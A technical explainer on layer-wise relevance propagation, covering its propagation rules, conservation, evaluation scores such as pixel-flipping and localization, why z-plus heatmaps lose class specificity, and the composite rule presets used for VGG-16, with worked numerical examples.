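# Composite rule presets for layer-wise relevance propagation and the evidence behind them

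## Relevance propagation, its rules and how explanations are scored

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a neural network's output on a single input. It takes one output number, such as the network's score for "rooster" on a photograph, and divides it among the pixels, words or measurements in the input. The share assigned to a neuron or an input feature is its relevance. For an image, the pixel relevances form a heatmap, in which positive values mark evidence for the class and negative values mark evidence against it. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

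Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is defined as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, so users must choose a propagation rule for each layer, the formula by which the layer passes relevance back to its inputs. Early papers applied one rule to every layer (a uniform rule). By 2019, it had become common to use different rules in different parts of a network, a previously unwritten practice that Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) describe in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. A composite is a mapping from layers to rules, and a preset is a named composite that a software toolkit provides with its parameters already set.

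### A convolutional classifier

Researchers have studied LRP most closely on convolutional image classifiers, and VGG-16, published in 2014, is a standard example. It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and returns 1,000 scores, one for each category in the ImageNet photo collection. It has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. Samek, Arras and colleagues report in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that it has 138 million weights and needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image.

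A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it and adds a constant called the bias. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative results with zero. After every few convolutions, a pooling layer shrinks the picture. VGG-16 does this by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. In the dense layers at the end, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The final layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

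Apart from pooling and the softmax, all of this comes down to one formula. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ the weight from $j$ to $k$, and $b_k$ the bias, then

$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = \max(0, z_k).$$

The product $a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. Most LRP rules divide relevance according to these contributions, but in different ways.

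### The backward pass

LRP starts after a forward pass has computed all the activations. The user picks an output neuron, usually the predicted class, and sets its relevance to its logit and the relevance of every other output to zero. Picking a different class shows which parts of the image support that class.

Each neuron $k$ then splits its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. A neuron $j$ in the lower layer adds up the shares it receives from all the neurons above it, and the total is $R_j$. The procedure repeats, layer by layer, down to the pixels. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to current in an electrical circuit: whatever enters a node must leave it, so the amount that arrives at the far end equals the amount injected,

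$$\sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = \dots = f(x).$$

In practice the sum is usually a little off. A bias helps to make up $z_k$, but no neuron in the layer below can collect its share. Many rules also add a small stabilizer $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by something close to zero, and this takes a cut as well. Bach and colleagues worked out the loss exactly. For $z_k \ge 0$, the shares that neuron $k$ passes down add up to

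$$R_k\left(1 - \frac{b_k + \varepsilon}{z_k + \varepsilon}\right).$$

A positive bias absorbs relevance, a sufficiently negative one adds some, and a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs all of it. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that conservation between layers is exact when the network has no biases or when the rule leaves them out. The sample code from Montavon and colleagues leaves them out by setting the biases to zero before propagating relevance. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) writes the attribution step as a matrix and calls a method conserving if every column sums to 1.

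Layers without weights need their own treatment. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. At a max-pooling layer, Bach and colleagues gave all of it to the largest input. Montavon and colleagues recommend splitting it in proportion to the activations in the block, because the explanation then changes smoothly when two inputs are nearly tied. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply.

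Many later networks place batch normalization next to their convolutions. At test time it rescales and shifts activations by fixed amounts, and LRP assigns relevance differently depending on whether this step is a separate layer. Canonization avoids this by rewriting the network into an equivalent form before LRP runs, usually by folding the scale and shift into the weights and bias of a neighbouring layer. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) apply canonization to several families of image classifier in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*.

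### The propagation rules

The **z rule**, also known as LRP-0, is proportional sharing with nothing added:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k.$$

It treats positive and negative contributions equally. Its weakness is that the shares can grow without bound when large contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel, because the denominator $z_k$ is then tiny.

The **epsilon rule** puts a stabilizer there, with the same sign as $z_k$ so that it always pushes the denominator away from zero:

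$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k.$$

The $\varepsilon$ term absorbs most of the relevance of neurons with weak or contradictory inputs, but little of the relevance of strongly driven neurons. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore makes the heatmap sparser and more stable.

The **gamma rule** increases the positive weights before sharing. Writing $w_{jk}^+$ for the positive part of a weight (the weight itself if positive, otherwise zero), and leaving biases aside,

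$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\, R_k.$$

Positive contributions count $1 + \gamma$ times and negative ones count once. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* reports that a larger $\gamma$, especially in the lower layers, makes explanations more robust and brings them closer to the Shapley value, a game-theoretic standard for dividing a joint payoff among players.

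The **z-plus rule** drops negative contributions altogether:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\, R_k.$$

If the relevance at the top is positive, every relevance below it is positive or zero, so a z-plus heatmap cannot show evidence against the class. The z-plus formula is also called excitation backprop.

The gamma rule moves from the z rule to the z-plus rule as $\gamma$ increases. With $\gamma = 0$, the extra term disappears, leaving the z rule. If the numerator and denominator are both divided by $\gamma$, the plain weights become $w_{jk}/\gamma$, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ grows, so only $a_j w_{jk}^+$ remains in each. Practitioners mostly use values well below 1, which are closer to the z rule.

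The **alpha-beta rule** shares relevance separately over positive and negative contributions and then combines the two results. Let $p_{jk}$ be the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ if it is positive, and $n_{jk}$ the contribution if it is negative, each being zero otherwise. With $P_k$ and $N_k$ as their totals over all the inputs of neuron $k$, the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{p_{jk}}{P_k} - \beta\, \frac{n_{jk}}{N_k} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

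With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, this is the z-plus rule. The other common setting, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, also lets negative relevance into the heatmap, with a fixed weight. Older papers use a different sign convention for $\beta$. Bach and colleagues wrote a plus before $\beta$ and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues kept that form. Their $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ is therefore the same rule as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in papers that write a minus before $\beta$.

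The **flat rule** ignores weights and activations. A neuron with $n$ inputs gives each of them the same amount:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{1}{n}\, R_k.$$

In a convolutional layer, this spreads relevance evenly over the image patch the filter covered, which blurs the heatmap. In a dense layer, it would give every input the same relevance and the explanation would be lost, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues call it unsuitable there.

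The **box rule** is for the input layer only. It uses the lowest value $l_i$ and the highest value $h_i$ that pixel $i$ can take, where zero must lie within that range. For a positive weight let $q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}$, and for a negative weight let $q_{ij} = (h_i - x_i)\,|w_{ij}|$. The rule shares relevance in proportion to these quantities:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

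$q_{ij}$ is never negative. A pixel therefore receives relevance according to how far its value is from the bound at which it would have contributed least. Even a pixel with value zero can receive relevance, which is impossible under the z rule.

A small example shows how much the rules differ. Suppose a neuron has relevance 12, no bias, and three inputs that contributed +3, +1 and −1, so that $z_k = 3$.

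| Rule | Input contributing +3 | Input contributing +1 | Input contributing −1 | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 12 | 4 | −4 | 12 |
| epsilon, ε = 1 | 9 | 3 | −3 | 9 |
| gamma, γ = 0.25 | 11.25 | 3.75 | −3 | 12 |
| z-plus | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 18 | 6 | −12 | 12 |
| flat | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

In the alpha-beta row, the only negative input receives −12, and it would still receive −12 if its contribution were −0.01, because the rule normalizes negative contributions separately from positive ones. The z, epsilon and gamma rules normalize them together, so the relevance each input receives depends on the proportion between the two sides.

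### The z rule and gradient times input

Gradient times input is a simpler way to make a heatmap. It multiplies each pixel value by the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel. In a ReLU network, applying the z rule to every layer produces exactly the same heatmap.

The proof is short. Let $g_k$ be the derivative of the logit with respect to the activation $a_k$, and suppose that at some layer $R_k = a_k g_k$. At the top this is true, since the relevance is the logit itself and its derivative with respect to itself is 1. An active ReLU neuron has $a_k = z_k$, so the denominator of the z rule cancels:

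$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, z_k g_k = a_j \sum_k w_{jk} g_k = a_j g_j.$$

The sum includes only active neurons, because inactive ones have zero activation, and so no relevance, and pass no gradient. The relation therefore also holds one layer down, and repeating the argument layer by layer gives $R_i = x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$ at the pixels. The relation also holds through max-pooling if all the relevance goes to the largest input, because the gradient follows the same route.

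Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this as a special case of a wider result and credit two groups with showing it in 2016. They show that for any activation function $\sigma$, the epsilon rule is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ replaces the derivative at each neuron. The ratio equals the derivative for ReLU, but for functions that are not zero at zero, such as the sigmoid, it can become very large when $z$ is small. In their experiments, the relevance then concentrated on a few features.

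In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases. The algebra above also holds with biases, as long as the bias stays in the denominator. The further claim that the relevances add up to the logit requires a network without biases.

With a small $\varepsilon$, the match is close but not exact. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the rule as gradient times input, because this involves no division and no arbitrary stabilizer that dampens the result. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) observes that the epsilon rule and gradient times input both implicitly use zero as a reference, so they measure a feature's relevance against zero even when zero has no meaning for that feature. For a ReLU network, the uniform z rule and gradient times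 input are the same method, so a benchmark that includes both tests that method twice.

### Scores for explanations

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations stayed below 0.5. Nobody has a correct heatmap for a network like VGG-16, so researchers score heatmaps on properties that a good one should have.

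**Pixel-flipping** tests whether the pixels with high relevance matter to the network. The evaluator removes all the pixels one at a time, from most to least relevant, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. Bach and colleagues ran the first version on handwritten digits coded as −1 for white and 1 for black, so flipping a pixel meant changing its sign. The score for the correct digit dropped slowly when they flipped pixels with relevance near zero, but it dropped sharply when they flipped high-relevance pixels, and flipping the top pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8.

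Photographs have no such natural opposite for a pixel. **Region perturbation**, which Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced to carry the test over to colour images, replaces whole patches. Papers report the outcome in two ways that point in opposite directions. The area under the curve of outputs is better when low. The area over the perturbation curve (AoPC) is better when high. After $L$ steps, with $x^{(0)}$ the intact image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ replacements, it is

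$$\mathrm{AoPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right),$$

averaged over many images. Some studies also remove the least relevant regions first, in which case a good ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible.

A good score on either test means that the top-ranked pixels affect the output under the replacement used. Both tests use only the order of the relevances, so the score does not reflect their size. The choice of replacement also affects the score. A grey square hides a flower well, as Bach and colleagues remark, but it does not hide a grey road or the fur of a koala. Some studies of LRP paint patches black and others blur them, so their scores are not directly comparable.

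**Localization scores** compare the heatmap with an annotation of where the object is. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use the *inside-total ratio*, the positive relevance inside the object's bounding box divided by all positive relevance, along with a version weighted for object size:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}},$$

where $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image in pixels. A heatmap that is the same everywhere gets a $\mu$ equal to the fraction of the image that the box covers, and a $\mu_w$ of exactly 1. Large objects make $\mu$ easy to inflate, and the weighting corrects for that.

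*Mass accuracy* is nearly the same quantity, the share of total relevance inside the object's mask or box. *Rank accuracy* depends only on how the pixels rank by relevance. If the mask covers $K$ pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the $K$ most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask. A few extreme pixels can dominate mass accuracy but have little effect on rank accuracy. *Grid pointing* needs no annotation. The evaluator tiles images of different classes into one mosaic, explains the logit of one class, and measures how much of the positive relevance falls in the right cell. With four cells, a uniform heatmap would score 0.25.

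A high localization score shows that relevance sits on the object, but not that the network relied on the object. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap would score badly. Before using the score, Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether networks do rely on the object. On ImageNet and the Pascal VOC photo collection, they covered either the object or everything else with the dataset's mean colour. Covering the object lowered the logit of the true class more, most clearly for small objects. That supports using the score as an average over many images, though context could still matter in many individual images. Bach and colleagues had rejected object masks for their digits because the background can be evidence too. The blank space at the top of a 4, for example, is good evidence that it is not a 9, so an explanation should be able to mark it. ImageNet photographs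 also tend to have their subject in the middle, so a method that always highlighted the centre would score fairly well.

Three further scores concern the heatmap itself. **Sparseness** measures how concentrated the relevance is, commonly with the Gini index. A high value means that a few pixels hold most of the relevance. This makes the heatmap easy to read, but those pixels may not be the ones the classifier relied on. When Pahde and colleagues applied uniform z-plus to DenseNet-121, another image classifier, canonization lowered sparseness from 0.66 to 0.62 but improved the region-perturbation score from 0.15 to 0.31.

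**Average sensitivity** measures stability as the average change in the heatmap when the evaluator repeatedly adds small random changes to the input. Lower is better, because a low value shows that near-identical images get near-identical explanations. It does not show that the explanations are correct, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every input would get a perfect score of zero.

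The **random-logit test** compares the heatmap for the true class with the heatmap for another class chosen at random. Pahde and colleagues describe the score as a distance but count lower values as better. Their results seem to fit a similarity instead, since uniform z-plus, whose heatmaps hardly change between classes, scores 1.00 on VGG-16. If the score is a similarity, a low value shows that the explanation depends on the chosen class, but not that either heatmap is correct. A high value is not always a fault, because heatmaps for different classes may all highlight the same object when an image contains only one. Pahde and colleagues also found that canonization often raised this score while improving localization.

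## Why different layers get different rules

When one rule is applied to every layer of a deep image classifier, the heatmaps tend to be either noisy or nearly the same for every class. The noise occurs with the z and epsilon rules, which keep negative contributions, and the similarity across classes occurs with the z-plus rule, which drops them. Composites keep negative contributions near the output, where they help separate the classes, and limit them closer to the input, where they add up to noise.

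### Noise from the z rule

In a ReLU network, the uniform z rule gives the same heatmap as gradient times input, so it has the same faults as the gradient. The network is linear within small regions of input space, so the gradient is constant inside each region and jumps at the border, where some neuron switches on or off. A deep network has so many regions that a tiny change to a photograph can alter the gradient a lot while hardly changing the logit. Balduzzi and colleagues described this in 2017 as the shattered gradients problem. The heatmap reflects the gradient of whichever region the photograph falls in, and much of it looks like speckle.

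Cancellation between positive and negative contributions makes this worse. Suppose a neuron's positive contributions total 2 and its negative ones total −1. For each unit of relevance the neuron receives, the z rule passes down +2 and −1, which sum to 1 but have a total absolute value of 3. The gamma rule with γ = 0.25 passes down about +1.67 and −0.67, which reduces the total absolute value to about 2.33. Under z-plus, it stays at 1.

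Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, show how this growth can compound over a whole network. Let $c_l$ be the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any active neuron in layer $l$. If all $L$ layers use the gamma rule, the heatmap for a logit $f$ satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_i |R_i|}{|f|} \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1 + \gamma + c_l}{1 + \gamma - c_l}.$$

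In a network of thirteen layers, each with a ratio of one half, the bound would be about 1.6 million for the z rule, about 61,000 for γ = 0.25 and exactly 1 for z-plus. Real heatmaps can stay far below this worst case because relevances of opposite sign cancel when they meet at the same neuron. Even a small γ lowers the factor a lot. For a layer whose ratio is 0.95, it falls from 39 with γ = 0 to 20 with γ = 0.05 and about 7 with γ = 0.25.

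Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the uniform z rule localized better than uniform alpha-beta on a shallower network but came last on VGG-16. They attribute its poor localization on VGG-16 to shattered gradients. However, they tested the two networks on different photo collections, so depth may not fully explain the difference.

### One heatmap for every class

The z-plus rule removes the noise, but it can produce nearly the same heatmap for different classes. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) showed this in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They explained three ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) with the box rule in the first convolution and z-plus in every layer above. For each photograph, they made one heatmap for each of the top three classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four were almost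 identical. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the "zebra" and "African elephant" heatmaps each marked both animals.

Gu and colleagues attributed this to the ReLUs and the max-pooling layers. On a given image, the same neurons are active and each pooling block selects the same pixels whichever class the user picks, so relevance always reaches the same places. This explains where relevance can go but not how much arrives, because the gradient passes through the same ReLUs and pooling layers and still differs between classes.

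Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, reject this explanation and offer a mathematical one. One step of z-plus multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix $Z_l^+$, whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the share of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes to neuron $j$. No entry is negative. The heatmap is a product of such matrices applied to the relevances $r$ at the output:

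$$R = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r.$$

The columns of the first matrix are vectors with no negative coordinates, so they all lie within a cone. Multiplying by a second non-negative matrix replaces them with non-negative combinations of them, which stay inside the cone. The cone narrows with each further matrix until all the vectors point the same way. The product is then a rank-one matrix, $u v^\top$, and multiplying it by any $r$ gives $u$ times a number. Choosing another class changes only that number, and rescaling the heatmap for display removes the difference. The theorem assumes that the sequence of matrices has a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal.

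A made-up example shows how fast this happens. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and the second sends 40% and 60%. After two layers, relevance that started at the first neuron is split 61/39, and relevance that started at the second is split 52/48. After five layers, the splits are 57.2/42.8 and 57.0/43.0. Each layer shrinks the gap between them to 30% of its previous size, so in a deep network the final split depends little on which neuron was chosen at the top.

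Convolutions slow the collapse because each filter covers a small neighbourhood, so distant parts of the image mix only after several layers. A 1 × 1 convolution does not mix positions at all, so the collapse happens only among the channels at each position.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by propagating two random relevance vectors down from the top of a network and measuring their cosine similarity at lower layers. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They used 200 images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer classifier for small pictures. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity under z-plus exceeded 0.999999. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 passed 0.99 on the large networks, although it keeps negative contributions. Raising α to 5 weakened the effect on VGG-16 but made the heatmaps noisy.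 The vectors did not converge under the uniform z rule or under DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each activation with its value on a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. DeepLIFT did converge when they removed that mixing, which is good evidence that losing negative values causes the convergence.

They also ran the random-logit test and compared the results using a structural similarity index, where 1 means the pictures are identical. Methods that converged scored close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

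A third test replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The heatmaps from the converging methods hardly changed. Binder (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, warns against selecting or dismissing a method on this kind of check alone. The case against uniform z-plus does not depend on this test, because the other two leave the weights unchanged. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a different interpretation of the insensitivity, in which these heatmaps show the input information that a decision used and do not score the inputs. It also criticizes earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new.

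Gu and colleagues proposed a fix that keeps z-plus. They compute a second heatmap for "everything but zebra", subtract it from the zebra heatmap and keep the positive values. This separated the zebra from the elephant and put the strongest pixels inside the object's bounding box more often. They also covered the most relevant spot with a 9 × 9 patch of average colour and measured how far the activation for the true class fell. On VGG-16 it fell by 0.371 with plain z-plus, and by 0.384 and 0.391 with two versions of the fix. It fell most, by 0.448, with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that Sixt and colleagues found to ignore the later layers. Most ImageNet photographs show one object, so a method can do well on this test without telling classes apart. That may also be why the problem went unnoticed for so long. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction leaves the convergence in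 place.

### Trading stability for class sensitivity

Maess and colleagues measure both failures using the singular values of one matrix. Each column of the matrix is one class's heatmap divided by its sum. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. A large $\sigma_1$ means that relevance can grow a lot on the way down, so they use $1/\sigma_1$ to measure stability. They use $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$ to measure sensitivity to the class. If every singular value after the first is zero, all the heatmaps are rescaled copies of one pattern, which is the rank-one case again.

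Stability alone does not make a rule useful. Binder (2026) derives $\sqrt{R/S}$ as a singular value for any rule that conserves relevance between $S$ inputs and $R$ outputs, so the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, can never be lower than that. A rule that gave every pixel the same relevance for every class would reach this minimum exactly.

For VGG-16, Maess and colleagues used the box rule in the first layer, varied γ in the first three convolutional blocks, and scored the heatmaps for 100 images. Raising γ from 0.005 to 0.3 turned noisy, class-specific heatmaps into clean but much less specific ones. The product of the scores for low noise and class specificity peaked at γ = 0.04. Pixel-flipping and an entropy-based score both gave their best results at 0.3, so the best γ depends on the score used.

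The peak value was only 1.24, so the leading pattern still accounted for about 65% of the sum of squared singular values. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a black image and uses no propagation rule, scored 1.26, so some overlap between the heatmaps of different classes is not unique to LRP.

### Sparing the dense head from z-plus

The convergence argument holds only if every matrix in the product is non-negative. A preset can break that condition by using the z or epsilon rule in the dense layers at the top, often called the head, and z-plus only in the convolutions, where noise is the bigger problem. Relevance then leaves the head with both positive and negative values. In VGG-16 it arrives at a 7 × 7 grid of positions, where the cells over a cat can be positive and those over a dog negative. Each convolution below spreads relevance only over nearby pixels,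 so much of this separation can survive.

Another reason to avoid alpha-beta rules, including z-plus, in the last layer is that, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out, they assume positive activations, and logits can be negative.

Sixt and colleagues tested this mixture, with the z rule in the dense layers and alpha-beta (α = 1 or 2) in the convolutions. On VGG-16 it partly worked. The heatmap now changed when they randomized the upper weights, and relevance did not converge within the dense layers, but it began to converge as soon as it entered the convolutions. The dense layers could make a whole area of the heatmap stronger or weaker, but could not change which details stood out within it. A user can therefore expect such a heatmap to separate a cat from a dog beside it, but the pattern of whiskers and ears may not be specific to "cat".

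The mixture of rules did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network averages over all positions before its single dense layer, so the gradient from above is the same everywhere on the last 7 × 7 grid. A few 3 × 3 convolutions are enough to mix all the positions on a grid that small. Composites designed for VGG-16 may therefore do less for networks that end this way.

### A worked example

A tiny invented network makes the arithmetic visible. It has two inputs, the brightness of patch 1 and patch 2, both equal to 1. The lower layer plays the part of the convolutions:

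$$h_1 = 3x_1 - x_2 = 2, \qquad h_2 = -x_1 + 2x_2 = 1.$$

The head has two neurons and a logit for "cat":

$$p_1 = h_1 + h_2 = 3, \qquad p_2 = h_2 = 1, \qquad f_{\text{cat}} = p_1 - p_2 = 2.$$

The neuron $h_2$ raises both $p_1$ and $p_2$, and these effects cancel in the logit. Near this input, the logit is $h_1 = 3x_1 - x_2$, so patch 1 counts for "cat" and patch 2 counts against it.

With **the z rule in every layer**, the logit's relevance of 2 splits in proportion to the contributions +3 and −1, so $p_1$ gets 3 and $p_2$ gets −1. Then $p_1$ passes 2 of its 3 to $h_1$ and 1 to $h_2$. The −1 from $p_2$ also goes to $h_2$, which ends with 0. Finally, $h_1$ splits its 2 in proportion to +3 and −1, which gives the heatmap (3, −1).

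If every layer uses the z-plus rule, $p_1$ receives the whole 2, because the connection from $p_2$ to the logit is negative. It passes 1.33 to $h_1$ and 0.67 to $h_2$. The only positive contribution to $h_1$ comes from patch 1, and the only one to $h_2$ comes from patch 2, so the heatmap is (1.33, 0.67). Patch 2 gets a third of the relevance even though it is evidence against "cat", because the rule ignores negative contributions and so doesn't account for $h_2$ canceling out.

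**The z rule in the head, another rule below.** The head again gives 2 to $h_1$ and 0 to $h_2$, so only the split of $h_1$ changes:

- Z-plus gives all of it to patch 1, for a heatmap of (2, 0).
- Gamma with γ = 0.25 turns the contributions +3 and −1 into +3.75 and −1, which sum to 2.75. The shares of 2 are 2.73 and −0.73.
- Alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1 gives patch 1 twice the relevance and patch 2 minus once the relevance, or (4, −2).
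- The box rule applies if this layer is the input layer. With pixel values between 0 and 2, the quantities it compares are (1 − 0) × 3 = 3 and (2 − 1) × 1 = 1, so the result is (1.5, 0.5).
- The flat rule halves the relevance, giving (1, 1).

| Head | Lower layer | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | z | 3 | −1 |
| z-plus | z-plus | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| z | z-plus | 2 | 0 |
| z | gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.73 | −0.73 |
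| z | alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 |
| z | box, range 0 to 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| z | flat | 1 | 1 |

Every row sums to 2, so we can't use conservation to choose the best one. We can instead compare the rows with the Shapley values, which average what each patch adds to the logit over the two orders in which the patches can appear. The logit is 2 with both patches, 3 with patch 1 alone, 0 with patch 2 alone and 0 with neither, so the Shapley values are 2.5 for patch 1 and −0.5 for patch 2. The gamma row is closest to these values, and γ = 2/3 would match them exactly, but a different row could be closest with other weights.

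The example is too shallow to show either failure, because both come from depth. All its neurons stay active for small changes to the input, so the gradients don't shatter and the uniform z rule looks sensible. The heatmaps for different classes don't collapse into one either. If the network had a "dog" logit equal to $p_2$, uniform z-plus would explain it with (0, 1), whereas it explains "cat" with (1.33, 0.67). Two patches are also too few to show whether the flat rule makes a large heatmap easier to read or only blurs it.

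### The reasons given for each zone

The developers of LRP justify the choice of rule with a theory called deep Taylor decomposition. It treats the relevance of a neuron as its activation times a constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$, and asks how far the current inputs are from a reference point, usually one at which the neuron would just fall silent. An input's share is the distance it has moved from that point, times its weight and the constant:

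$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = (a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k.$$

Different reference points give different rules. In the example, $h_1$ has activation 2 and relevance 2, so its constant is 1. For the input (1, 1), the reference point is (0, 0) under the z rule, about (0.09, 0.27) under gamma with γ = 0.25, (0.33, 1) under z-plus and (0.5, 1.5) under the box rule. Putting these points into the formula reproduces the shares in the table.

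Samek and colleagues use this picture to explain the zones. The z rule's reference point, the origin, is far from any real image, which brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. They would therefore reserve the z rule for simple functions such as the very top layers. The epsilon rule moves the reference point closer to the data, and they report that it works well in the dense layers and the topmost convolutions. Further down, the many successive nonlinear layers make it hard to tell whether a single pixel contributed positively or negatively, so they prefer rules that favour positive contributions, which in effect assign relevance to groups of pixels. Pixels need a separate rule because, unlike ReLU activations, they can be negative after normalization. The box rule keeps its reference point within the range of valid pixel values.

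Gu and colleagues dispute the theory's premise, which they take to be that relevance equals activation. They say this holds only in the last layer. Samek and colleagues require only that relevance equal activation times a constant, which may differ from neuron to neuron. They argue that this constant depends on the lower-layer activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the influence of any one activation. The argument makes their assumption plausible for the z, epsilon and gamma rules but does not prove it.

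A more serious limitation is that the theory applies to each layer separately. Z-plus has a valid derivation in every hidden layer, but using it throughout a deep network produces explanations that are no longer specific to the class. Composites also use the flat rule and alpha-beta with β above 0, which have no such derivation.

Samek and colleagues do not treat the zones as universal. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with z-plus in every hidden layer because it has no parameter to tune, though they find it somewhat unselective on typical image classifiers. With this setup, it is worth comparing the heatmaps of two classes before trusting either.

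### How the recipe arose

Composites grew out of several separate fixes. In a 2016 follow-up to their original paper, Bach and colleagues used the flat rule in the lower layers. By stopping the detailed propagation early and spreading the remaining relevance evenly, they could control how coarse the heatmap was. (Samek and colleagues credit the flat rule to a later study, from 2019.) Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the heatmap picks out small features if the flat rule is used only at the input, but shows only roughly where the animal is if the rule is used in all the convolutions.

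In 2017 Lapuschkin and colleagues mixed rules to study networks that predict age and gender from photographs of faces. According to Sixt and colleagues, they used the z rule in the final dense layers and alpha-beta in the convolutions. They also used the flat rule near the input, which helped them compare networks of different depths. By then the main parts of the composite approach were in place.

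Lapuschkin and colleagues used a composite again in their 2019 study of "Clever Hans" predictors, which are classifiers that rely on accidental features of their training data. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The researchers found such classifiers by grouping large numbers of heatmaps. Their results show that heatmaps made with a composite can help find faults, but they did not test whether the composite found more faults than a uniform rule would have.

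The same year, Montavon and colleagues set out the recipe in a book chapter, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview*. It recommends the z rule for the upper layers, epsilon for the middle, gamma for the lower layers and the box rule for pixels. People often shorten this to "epsilon for dense layers, gamma for convolutions", which is wrong for the chapter's own VGG-16 example. The accompanying code, Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), last revised in September 2019, divides the network as follows:

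| Part of VGG-16 | Rule |
|---|---|
| Three dense layers | z |
| Upper six convolutions (blocks 4 and 5) | epsilon, ε = 0.25 times the layer's root-mean-square $z$ |
| Next six convolutions (the rest of blocks 1 to 3) | gamma, γ = 0.25 |
| First convolution | box |

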